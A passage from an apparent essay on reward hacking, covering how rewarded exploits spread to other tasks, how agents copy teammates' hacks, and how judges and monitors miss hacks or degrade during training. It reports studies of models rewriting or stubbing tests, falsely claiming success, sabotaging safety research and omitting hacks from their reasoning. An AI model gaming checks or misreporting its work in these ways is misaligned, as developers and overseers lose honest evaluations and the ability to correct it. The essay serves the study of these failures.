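| Neo-slide | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hip-gliding robot | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolved radio | Yes | Divided | No | Divided | — | Yes |
| Box surfing | Yes | Divided | No | Yes | — | Yes |
| Boat in the lagoon | Yes | No | No | Yes | — | Yes |
| Hallucinated Oracle | Yes | No | No | No | — | Yes |
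| Tokamak coils | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | — | No |
| Altered reference answer | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. The evolved radio is marked as divided on the evaluator because its signal was real but measured as steady only in the scoring code. The hip-gliding robot gets a "yes" for permission because the researchers deliberately removed the rule against falling over.

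Checking against the written rules is the least useful test here. Nearly every case passes, including the boat and the hallucinating agent, because the designers failed to foresee them. The same test would probably reject more in a long-established game, where players have had years to close gaps. Almost every case also passes the harm test, because most took place in simulators, where there was hardly anyone to harm. That test would matter much more for a system that schedules patients.

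Counting the answers doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because the total leaves out the reasons behind them. The boat and the tokamak controller both get three answers in favour and two against, but for reasons that have little in common. The boat was harmless but useless as a racer, so its designers needed a different score. The physicists needed the controller to stop using certain coils because it was dangerous, even though it was effective.

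I think the evaluator test should come first, because a solution that corrupts the scoring, as the hallucinating agent's did, leaves the developer with no evidence about anything else. If the scoring was sound, the developer can then choose among the other tests according to what the solution is for. A mathematical record has to pass an independent check, and its designer's feelings about it hardly matter. A racing technique has to be acceptable to other drivers. For a controller attached to an expensive machine, the costs can outweigh an otherwise perfect result.

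This order doesn't settle whether box surfing was a discovery or a cheat, because box surfing depended on a flaw in the physics but didn't alter the scoring or harm anyone. Box surfing is reasonable evidence that competition produces new strategies, but it is worthless as evidence about how agents would use tools in a physically realistic world.

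## Whether rewarded exploits change how a model behaves elsewhere

An exploit can pass all of these tests and still be a bad thing to reward, if the reward also changes how the system behaves on other tasks. Box surfing carried little risk of this, because the hide-and-seek agents could only move, grab and lock. A language model that learns to fool a coding test may also give medical advice or check another model's work. People with different views of cultivation disagree most about how much rewarding an exploit changes behaviour on other tasks. The evidence for such spread is strongest for other loopholes and much more mixed for unrelated misbehaviour.

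### What a racing agent lacks

The agent that steered the boat in circles in the lagoon was trained on only one game. Its network turned the picture on the screen into steering commands. Its training included nothing about rules or cheating as people understand them, so it couldn't connect circling for points with padding an expense claim.

Even an agent like this can keep a habit after the reward for it is gone. Yosh's Trackmania driver kept sliding down the straights after he removed the bonus for sliding. But it was only a driving habit, and further training removed most of it.

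Before a language model is trained to write code, it learns from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about exam cheating and tax fraud and what people think of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats the exploits of older reinforcement learning as local bugs, but argues that large models' exploits are more strategic because these models can reason about how they are evaluated.

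*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the suspected mechanism as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". To take that step, the model would have to class the behaviour as bad and have some notion of itself as the one doing it. A racing agent does neither. Some language models may also lack a notion of themselves, since many open models struggle even to give their own name.

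Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a concept of cheating inside two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. The sentences in each pair were as alike as possible, except that one involved an illegitimate shortcut. For 60 of the pairs, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the ordinary sentence, h⁻, from its activity on the shortcut sentence, h⁺, and averaged the differences:

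d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Any other text then gets a "shortcut" score, *h* · *d*, which is high if the model's activity on that text, *h*, points in the same direction as *d*.

Wu and Tang trained the models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their answers. The shortcut score rose as hacking increased. In pairs of one attempt that hacked and one that didn't, the hacking attempt had the higher shortcut score 97% of the time. Similar scores for wordiness, formality and coding style were higher for the hacking attempt only 51% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

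So even small models seem to use a general idea of an illegitimate shortcut when they code. A deception score built the same way tracked the hacking less closely, and Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic corner-cutting. If that is right, hacking might lead more easily to other shortcuts than to lies or sabotage.

### From one loophole to the next

*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, trained language models on toy conversations in which an assistant games its task. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that a large share of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The hacks were low-stakes. In an invented example, an assistant whose poem will be scored on its number of rhymes writes the same rhyming word twenty times.

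The trained models went on to hack tasks they had never seen, including more realistic tasks and tasks with much more serious hacks. This is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than a particular trick. However, these models copied examples that someone else had written, whereas a model in reinforcement learning finds hacks itself and earns reward for them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues that did use rewards. They trained assistants on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, from simple gaming to tampering with the reward itself. Training on the early tasks made the later exploits more likely. In some cases, a model tampered with its reward without any training on tampering.

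IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four deliberately flawed training environments studied by a team led by IBM's Pin-Yu Chen. In one, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and models learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test but not when it looked like ordinary use. In another, models wrote summaries that were scored on word overlap instead of meaning. In a third, models wrote code in a file that also contained a score they could edit.

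In the remaining environment, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and the researchers audited some of the reports. Suppose a model earns 1 point for claiming to be correct, loses 1 point if an audit catches a false claim, and earns nothing for admitting a mistake. If audits cover a share *q* of the answers, a false claim earns on average

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

With these invented rewards, lying about a wrong answer earns 0.8 points on average if one answer in ten is audited. That average stays above zero unless audits cover at least half the answers. Chen's models likewise learned to claim success regardless of the truth when audits were infrequent.

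Nobody told the models to cheat, but exploits appeared in almost every case. In the self-grading and writing-style environments, models found the exploit by chance and training then amplified it. In the summary task, cheating increased the reward from the start.

Learning one exploit generally helped models succeed at others or discover them sooner, and a "student" model trained on the outputs of a cheating "teacher" also cheated more. IBM Research calls the exploits general skills but gives no percentages, so its account is better evidence that they spread than of how far they spread.

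How often exploits arise also depends on how hard the problems are to solve honestly. In Wu and Tang's experiment, Phi-4-mini and a weaker Llama model both began by rewriting the tests, but their programs failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems, had little success, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while the Llama model still returned to hacking. Here, too, the researchers had deliberately created the opportunity, since developers don't normally let a model edit its own tests.

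Yudelson and Ivanov found more limited spread in two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained both by reinforcement learning on a wide range of hackable coding environments, without telling them that hacks existed. In one environment, they tried to prevent any single trick from working on every task. But each test ran a command and checked whether the command reported success, so GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success.

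Both models then hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, including a chess task and the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. But they often tried only the first exploit they came up with. In a maze task, the reward function was easy to game, and a model could have discovered this by finding the file that contained it. The models rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited the file successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks but had only a weak general drive to use them.

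### From loopholes to lies and sabotage

Yudelson and Ivanov note that some but not all of the models in *School of Reward Hacks* misbehaved in ways that went beyond hacking. A forum essay, *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, mentions that training on tasks as innocent as poetry led them to fantasise about establishing dictatorships and encourage harmful actions.

Anthropic's experiment remains the best evidence that rewarded hacks can do the same. In it, a model that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but caused no broad misalignment.

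Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack fairly reliably when their prompts described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. With one version of the training, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials after one run and in 39% after a second run with the same settings. The two resulting models gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time.

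The hacking may not have caused all of this. In that version of the training, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. In two of the other models, the documents increased misalignment before any hacking took place. The small Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned after the same training with the hacks disabled.

Yudelson and Ivanov, whose models read no such documents, ran Anthropic's six misalignment tests before and after training. The misalignment scores were close to zero both times, except on a test of whether a model would disrupt its own monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed even before it learned to hack.

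The researchers then tried to cause misalignment on purpose. Partway through training, they added a warning that hacking was profoundly unsafe and a clear sign of a misaligned model, but they kept rewarding hacking. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered. The misalignment scores didn't change, and the models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found a possible side effect of forbidding a hack while rewarding it. The researchers trained four small open models under each of five prompts, from the most encouraging to the harshest. By the end of training, nearly all the passing programs were hacks under every prompt. The two prompts that condemned hacking only delayed it and reduced it modestly.

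But the prompts changed what some models wrote in their reasoning. The larger of two Qwen models openly described its hacks 98% of the time when the researchers requested them and about 1% when they forbade them, even though the reward gave no credit for concealment. The prohibition can't be the whole explanation, because this model openly described its hacks almost as rarely under the neutral prompt, and a Gemma model still openly described nearly 90% of its hacks under the prohibitions.

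In a multiple-choice test, the smaller Qwen model could still identify the tricks as hacks. But when the researchers asked about its own code, it often described the same tricks as ways to prevent hacking.

### Why the results differ

Kimi and GPT-OSS can become broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov caused this in both by training them on bad examples, as earlier researchers had done with insecure code. One possible explanation for the different results is that Anthropic and the UK institute first told their models about the hacks, in documents or prompts. Those models may then have treated reward hacking as part of a bad character, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned it only as a useful skill.

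The variety of hacks might also affect misalignment, but researchers disagree about whether more variety increases or reduces it. Golechha and colleagues used three hacks that a model could easily memorise. They suggested that a larger variety would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which might cause more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a larger variety and found less misalignment. They speculate that a model with only a few hacks may come to see itself as a reward hacker, while a model with many may learn only which hack to use where. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

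A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several private attempts to cause broad misalignment by rewarding models for hacks had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is. But Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and they consider their result almost no evidence about future models.

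Differences between models probably account for much of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training. If *r* is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and *r′* the rate afterwards, their measure of the change is

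Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. For 12 of the 13 sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers. Those models hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the changes, rather than the subject or the extra training.

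Even these extremes are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also became less capable, which may have inflated its score. The training method adjusted only part of each network and may have affected Qwen less because of its unusual design. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

They also found that a common test, a set of eight questions that many researchers use, can miss real changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, although the fuller test showed an increase in discrimination. A study that finds no spread using only those questions is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Yudelson and Ivanov's result is stronger because they also tested how their models behaved as agents.

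Most of the reinforcement learning experiments reward blatant hacks, such as quitting before any test can fail. The hacks in *School of Reward Hacks* are milder, but they still game the task. None of these studies rewards a language model for an exploit that its developers sincerely welcome, such as Krenn's ten-dimensional state. The evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid rewarding a model for fooling its evaluator than to avoid rewarding it for finding an unexpected method that works.

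### Copying a teammate

An exploit can also spread without further training, because AI agents read one another's work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* tested this by training two small models to hack and pairing them with other models as teammates. Each of the other models saw programs a teammate had written for different tasks before writing its own.

One teammate mostly added a file that changed how the testing software reported results. The other mostly made the program quit early. The table shows how often the other models' programs were hacks after they had seen ten of the teammate's programs:

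| Model | Teammate altered the test report | Teammate quit early |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other six models, all with open weights, copied hacks at most 0.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the altered report spread more easily because the file looks like ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse, whereas a bare command to quit has no obvious connection to the task.

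A model may have a low rate of hacking because it doesn't recognise the hack or can't reproduce it, rather than because it is well behaved. A low rate can also be misleading when a model gets more than one try. When the researchers showed models the test results and let them revise programs that had failed, GPT-5.5 used a hack in up to 30% of cases.

The hacks could also outlast the teammate that introduced them. The researchers set up chains in which each agent saw passing programs only from the agent before it. Suppose that a small share *x* of those programs are hacks and that each agent sees *k* of them. The chance that it sees a hack is about *kx*. If it copies a single hack with probability θ, and a share *u* of attempts pass when there is no hack to copy, the share of hacks at the next step is about *kθx/u*. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

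R = kθ / u

In an invented example, agents see five programs and copy a lone hack 10% of the time. On easy tasks, which the agents solve 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and the hacks die out. On hard tasks, which they solve 20% of the time, R is 2.5 and the hacks multiply until they are no longer rare. The experiments showed a similar pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but the hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks. In the hard-task chains that began with the quit-early hack, Gemini 3.1 Pro increasingly added comments justifying the hack, and the comments became more persuasive.

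The set-up was artificial in an important way, because the researchers had trained the hacking teammates first on documents about the testing software and then by reinforcement learning. Teammates with only one of these kinds of training passed on almost no hacks.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running ordinary released models. The programming problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents from writing code for particular tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, broke the rule 7% of the time.

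Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier programs and labelled each "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions explaining that programs which passed the tests would count as accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without that sentence, while 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with it.

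Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

The labels suggest that agents took acceptance as a kind of permission. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the file gave them a method too, since they had no honest way to pass the faulty test. Both explanations may be true, but the second makes the 94% a poor estimate for tasks that an agent can complete honestly.

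The habit was fairly short-lived. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled programs from six neighbours. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

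That spread happened on one programming problem. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams, it also never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An older Claude model had copied more than any other model in the table above, but the tasks and instructions were different, so the comparison doesn't show what changed between the versions.

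A developer who saves an exploit for study should therefore keep it out of the files that working agents read. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then. It is still unclear whether an accepted cheat causes lasting misbehaviour if it gets into a later model's training data. The IBM student models that learned from cheating teachers are a reason to expect at least some of the cheating to carry over.

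## Whether reviewers can still tell good solutions from bad ones

A developer can keep an accepted cheat away from other agents only after somebody has recognised it as a cheat. A developer who cultivates exploits also needs reviewers who can tell the good ones, which should be kept, from the bad ones, which should be removed. Reviewers misjudge solutions even when nobody has asked them to tolerate exploits, and asking them to do so adds new ways to make mistakes.

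### Rising rewards and a misleading picture

According to Dharna and colleagues, both StarCraft II exploits came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. In one exploit, the rewards rose because the agents had handed their units over to the game's built-in AI. The graph of rewards was probably accurate, since the units were winning more battles, but it didn't show that the built-in AI was controlling them.

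Rewards were just as misleading when agents kept enemy units alive to damage the units' regrowing shields again. Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and the reward counts only damage. Killing the unit earns 150 points, but stripping its shield ten times earns 500. On a graph of rewards, 500 points looks like more than three kills, even though the agents killed no enemies.

Watching the battles exposed the handover to the built-in AI, but watching the simulated robotic hand misled reviewers. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents without writing a reward function. A person occasionally compared two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward function from these choices. The single camera view gave few clues to distance, so a hand in front of an object could appear to be grasping it. Whenever a reviewer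 preferred such a clip, training reinforced that behaviour. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### How tolerance blurs the standard

Tolerating an exploit changes what a score measures. Suppose a coding model solves 70 of 100 tasks without exploits. The next version solves 66 that way and passes another ten through a loophole the developer allows. The score rises from 70 to 76 even though the model has become worse at programming. Anyone who knows about the loophole can subtract those ten passes, but only if someone counted them separately.

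Tolerating one shortcut also sets a precedent for the next. Suppose a developer lets an agent skip slow tests. Later the agent skips a test that sometimes fails for no clear reason, and a reviewer allows this because it resembles the first case. Then the agent skips a test that always fails, and adds a note calling it unreliable. A reviewer who had seen only the last case would probably have rejected it.

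By then the reviewer also can no longer rely on the rule "never skip a test", which takes almost no judgement to apply. Once some skipping is acceptable, the reviewer has to work out why the agent skipped each test, and the criteria for telling a discovery from a cheat often conflict. Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. For example, an inoculation prompt led Anthropic's monitoring software to let a hack through.

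Tolerating exploits doesn't have to make the standard unclear. Speedrunners allow drastic glitches and still judge runs fairly consistently, because each category states what it allows. Standards become unclear mainly when nobody has written the exceptions down, or when everyone has forgotten the reasons for them.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen to careful people. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. Each safe return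 seemed to confirm this, and later damage looked like something they already understood. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" and argued that nobody noticed how far the standard had moved because the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules.

A team that tolerates exploits could easily find an unexpected behaviour, think of a reason to accept it, and then take the lack of trouble as proof that it was right.

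The O-ring analogy understates the danger, because approving an exploit in training rewards it and so makes it more common, whereas approving a damaged seal did not cause more damage. The analogy also makes some exploits look worse than they are, because an exploit can be an improvement and damage to an O-ring never was. The robots that spun towards a light had a better method, and a reviewer who came to accept spinning had learned something.

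It also fits people better than AI judges. A fixed model that assesses each attempt separately can't get used to anything, because it doesn't remember what it approved before. Its standard can drift only if the developer shows it earlier rulings, retrains it on them or rewrites its instructions. A direct test would be to show a judge a series of increasingly doubtful solutions marked as accepted, then check whether it approves more of the next batch than a copy that hasn't seen them. Vaid's experiments with shared files come close to this test. Agents that saw an accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat, but they were writing programs rather than reviewing them.

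A developer can run a similar check on its own reviewers, whether they are people or models. Before allowing any exploit, it can set aside a few hundred cases with agreed verdicts. It can then mix some into the review queue every month and see whether the reviewers' verdicts have changed.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

An invented example shows what can be lost when standards change. Suppose 10,000 rollouts have passed their tests, and 200 of them are hacks. A strict judge catches 90% of the hacks but wrongly flags 3% of the honest solutions, while a lenient judge catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%.

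| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hacks caught | 180 | 120 |
| Honest solutions flagged | 294 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 474 | 218 |
| Share of flags that are hacks | 38% | 55% |
| Hacks that still earn reward | 20 | 80 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 96.9% | 98.2% |

The lenient judge rewards four times as many hacks as the stricter judge. It still looks better to anyone checking its work, because most of its flags are right and more of its verdicts are correct overall. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when hacks are this rare, since a judge that approved everything would be right 98% of the time.

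Their rarity also explains why most of the strict judge's flags are false alarms. If *h* is the share of solutions that are hacks, *r* the share of hacks the judge catches and *f* the share of honest solutions it flags, then the share of its flags that are hacks is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

If half the solutions were hacks, the figure would be 97% for the same strict judge. Hacking can be that common when the opportunity is obvious. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and the seven agents it tested hacked in 21% to 76% of runs on average.

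Whether training encourages hacking depends partly on how hard the task is to solve honestly. Suppose an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and the judge doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. A hack always passes, and an honest attempt passes with probability *s*. If the judge flags hacks with probability *r* and honest attempts with probability *f*, the average reward is 1 − *r* for a hack and *s*(1 − *f*) for an honest attempt. On tasks that the model solves honestly 20% of the time, the average reward under the strict judge is 0.1 for a hack and about 0.19 for an honest attempt, so training discourages hacking. Under the lenient judge, the averages are 0.4 and about 0.2, so training encourages it.

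If each round of training changes the ratio of hacks to honest attempts in proportion to these rewards, the ratio doubles every round under the lenient judge. The 9,800 honest solutions would have come from 49,000 attempts, so the ratio starts at about 1 to 245, and hacks would outnumber honest attempts after eight rounds. Under the strict judge, the ratio would roughly halve each round, but hacks would still gain on honest attempts in tasks the model solves less than about 10% of the time.

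Real training is more complicated than this, but small differences between judges matter when there are many rollouts. Reflection generated more than 100 million for Beam. If a tenth of that number passed their tests and contained the same share of hacks, the strict judge would reward 20,000 hacks and the lenient one 80,000.

Strictness also has a drawback, because 294 honest solutions receive no reward. A judge probably raises false alarms mostly on odd-looking solutions, which are the ones anyone hoping for a discovery would most want to keep.

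### How often real judges are wrong

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems whose tests the agents could read and edit, then compared seven language models as judges on 308 submissions. On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm, about a legitimate program that contained an adjustable number. On the ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. The ambiguous problems accounted for four of GPT-5's five mistakes but only 18 of the submissions.

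This supports the worry about losing a clear standard, because Gabor and colleagues thought a reasonable person could defend nearly all the disputed verdicts. It doesn't give a reliable error rate, because the submissions contained only 12 hacks and the researchers spot-checked the unflagged submissions.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of verdicts. The researchers collected coding attempts from a small model, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts, and had GPT-5.4 sort the attempts into eight defined categories. GPT-5.4 saw the original tests, the final files and the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro separately judged whether each of 107,035 attempts contained a shortcut, and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them. A human audit of 305 attempts, with some AI assistance, matched 97.0% of the final labels.

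But an early version of the labels missed 8,413 shortcut attempts, about a quarter of the eventual total, because the researchers had tried to save work by sending the judge only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed them. Even an excellent judge can't catch shortcuts in attempts it never receives. Most of the missed shortcuts hadn't worked, but they still matter because a model that tries to cheat and fails may succeed next time.

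Judges did far worse on subtler hacks. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had a Claude model write long coding conversations and told it to avoid hacks that were easy to spot. After three software engineers reviewed the results, 517 conversations remained, and just over half contained hacks. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one conversation at a time and 63% when given several to compare. Both missed hacks and false alarms lower these scores, and random guessing would score about 50% because the set is almost evenly divided.

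The judges also did better when more of the conversations in a group were honest. This is another reason to be cautious about tolerating exploits, because a judge that compares solutions needs honest ones in the batch, and a tolerated exploit no longer looks unusual if it spreads through most of them.

The results differ so much partly because the hacks differ. In the test split of Jiang and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the editable environment changed the tests, which leaves obvious evidence. A judge's score on such hacks is weak evidence of how it would handle a plausible program that solves the wrong problem.

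### When a model trains against its judge

A judge that is accurate at the start of training can be unreliable by the end. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the tests and penalised solutions that a judge flagged. They ran each set-up ten times, and with ordinary judges the model still learned to hack in most runs. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, none of the three models trained with an imperfect detector and a penalty learned the same hack. Three runs may have been too few to reveal the problem, or the detectors may have differed in some important way.

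The researchers also made artificial judges by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy worked as well as, or better than, real judges that had looked at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a real judge tends to make the same mistake about similar solutions, and training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

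In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other AI judges not used in the training lost 30% to 34% on the same solutions, so a second opinion from another model would have been of limited help. All four judges had scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy.

This makes the invented example too optimistic, because the judges' error rates in it stay fixed. If training reduces the strict judge's catch rate from 90% to 60%, the average reward for a hack rises from 0.1 to 0.4, just as it would if the developer had switched to the lenient judge, even though nobody decided to relax the standard.

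Even without a judge, easier problems reduced the share of runs in which the model learned to hack, from 100% on the hardest set to 60% on the easiest. In a separate task, a model was rewarded partly for the number of facts in the biographies it wrote, and it learned to invent facts. An ordinary judge did nothing to prevent this. Wong and colleagues stopped it by combining easier tasks with a more capable judge that flagged answers on weaker suspicion. But heavier penalties could backfire. Under one of the heaviest in the programming experiments, 40% of runs ended with a model that solved hardly any problems.

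Jiang and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes code. When they penalised what it flagged, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. Wong and colleagues had also tried similar detectors, which mostly failed unless they were trained on examples from the same task. Jiang and colleagues had tens of thousands of such examples. Their result is encouraging for known exploits, but a developer has no examples of a loophole that nobody has found.

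### What a model writes about its own exploits

Reviewers can also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, but a misplaced penalty in training can make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

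Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the number grew by the same 26%, to 126. A reviewer who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen a drop from 89 to 80 and reported a modest improvement, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

This is a point in favour of permission, since a model that isn't penalised for describing an exploit is easier to review. A developer who doesn't want to permit an exploit can penalise the exploit but not the reasoning, as Google tries to do. That is safer, but Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that penalties based only on a model's final output can also make its reasoning less open.

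## Who should decide

Somebody has to choose the standard that reviewers apply. Ideally, that person would understand what an exploit does and have nothing to gain from approving it. In practice, the people who know most about an exploit often benefit from it, and the people it might harm may not know it exists.

### The physicists' veto

The tokamak controller is a useful case because one group trained it and another ran the machine. DeepMind developed it with the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. A tokamak's magnetic coils must constantly make corrections, because an elongated plasma is unstable and losing control of it can damage the machine. According to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), nobody can measure the plasma's shape and position directly, so a control system has to estimate them from magnetic readings.

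EPFL's physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. DeepMind's agent learned by trial and error in a simulator, then ran on the real machine. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Martin Riedmiller said that a human engineer would never have steadied the plasma with the coils the agent used, because an engineer would have known it was a bad idea mechanically and the agent "didn't have this knowledge".

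DeepMind's researchers apparently didn't have it either, or they could have penalised the strain or withheld the coils from the start. Dharna and colleagues think that experts often leave out such limits because they seem too obvious to mention. The score evidently measured the plasma but not the wear on the machine, so a developer who looked only at the score would have seen a complete success.

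The physicists supplied the missing knowledge, and the team removed the coils from the agent's control and retrained it. It isn't clear which coils they removed. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* describes the system demonstrated in 2022 as controlling all 19 of the machine's control coils, so the restriction may have applied only to some experiments.

Even if the developers had known about the strain, they might have reached a different verdict from the owner's, because the machine wasn't theirs. Suppose each experiment with the extra coils is worth $20,000 to each partner but carries a 1% chance of damage that would cost the owner $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. The developer then gains $20,000 per experiment, the owner loses $30,000, and together they lose $10,000. A developer that considered only its own gains and losses would continue. In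 reality, DeepMind also had a stake in the machine, since a breakdown would have been, as Riedmiller put it, "very bad for all sides".

The veto also had little downside, because retraining produced a controller that worked without the coils. If the retrained controller had failed, the physicists would have had to weigh the strain against losing the result, and they would still have been the best people to make that decision.

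They were less reliable judges of what was possible. Riedmiller recalled that they had thought what the controller did was impossible, much as some Go players took Move 37 for an operator's mistake. Experts may also favour methods they have spent their careers on. I think these are reasons to give them the final word on what an exploit might damage, but not on whether a strange method can work, since an experiment can often settle that.

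### What each candidate knows and wants

The other candidates have different gaps in what they know and different reasons to lean one way:

| Who decides | What they know best | What might sway them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The scoring, the training records and how often an exploit occurs | A higher score and fewer repairs |
| Domain experts | Whether a result is sound and what it could damage | Loyalty to established methods |
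| Owners of affected equipment | What a failure would cost them | Little reason to accept risks that benefit others |
| User | Whether the result serves their purpose | A finished job, even at someone else's expense |
| Outside evaluators | How models compare under the same rules | Dependence on developers for access |
| Regulators | What the law requires and what companies must disclose | Political pressure |
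| Public | Which risks people are willing to accept | Little time to study individual cases |

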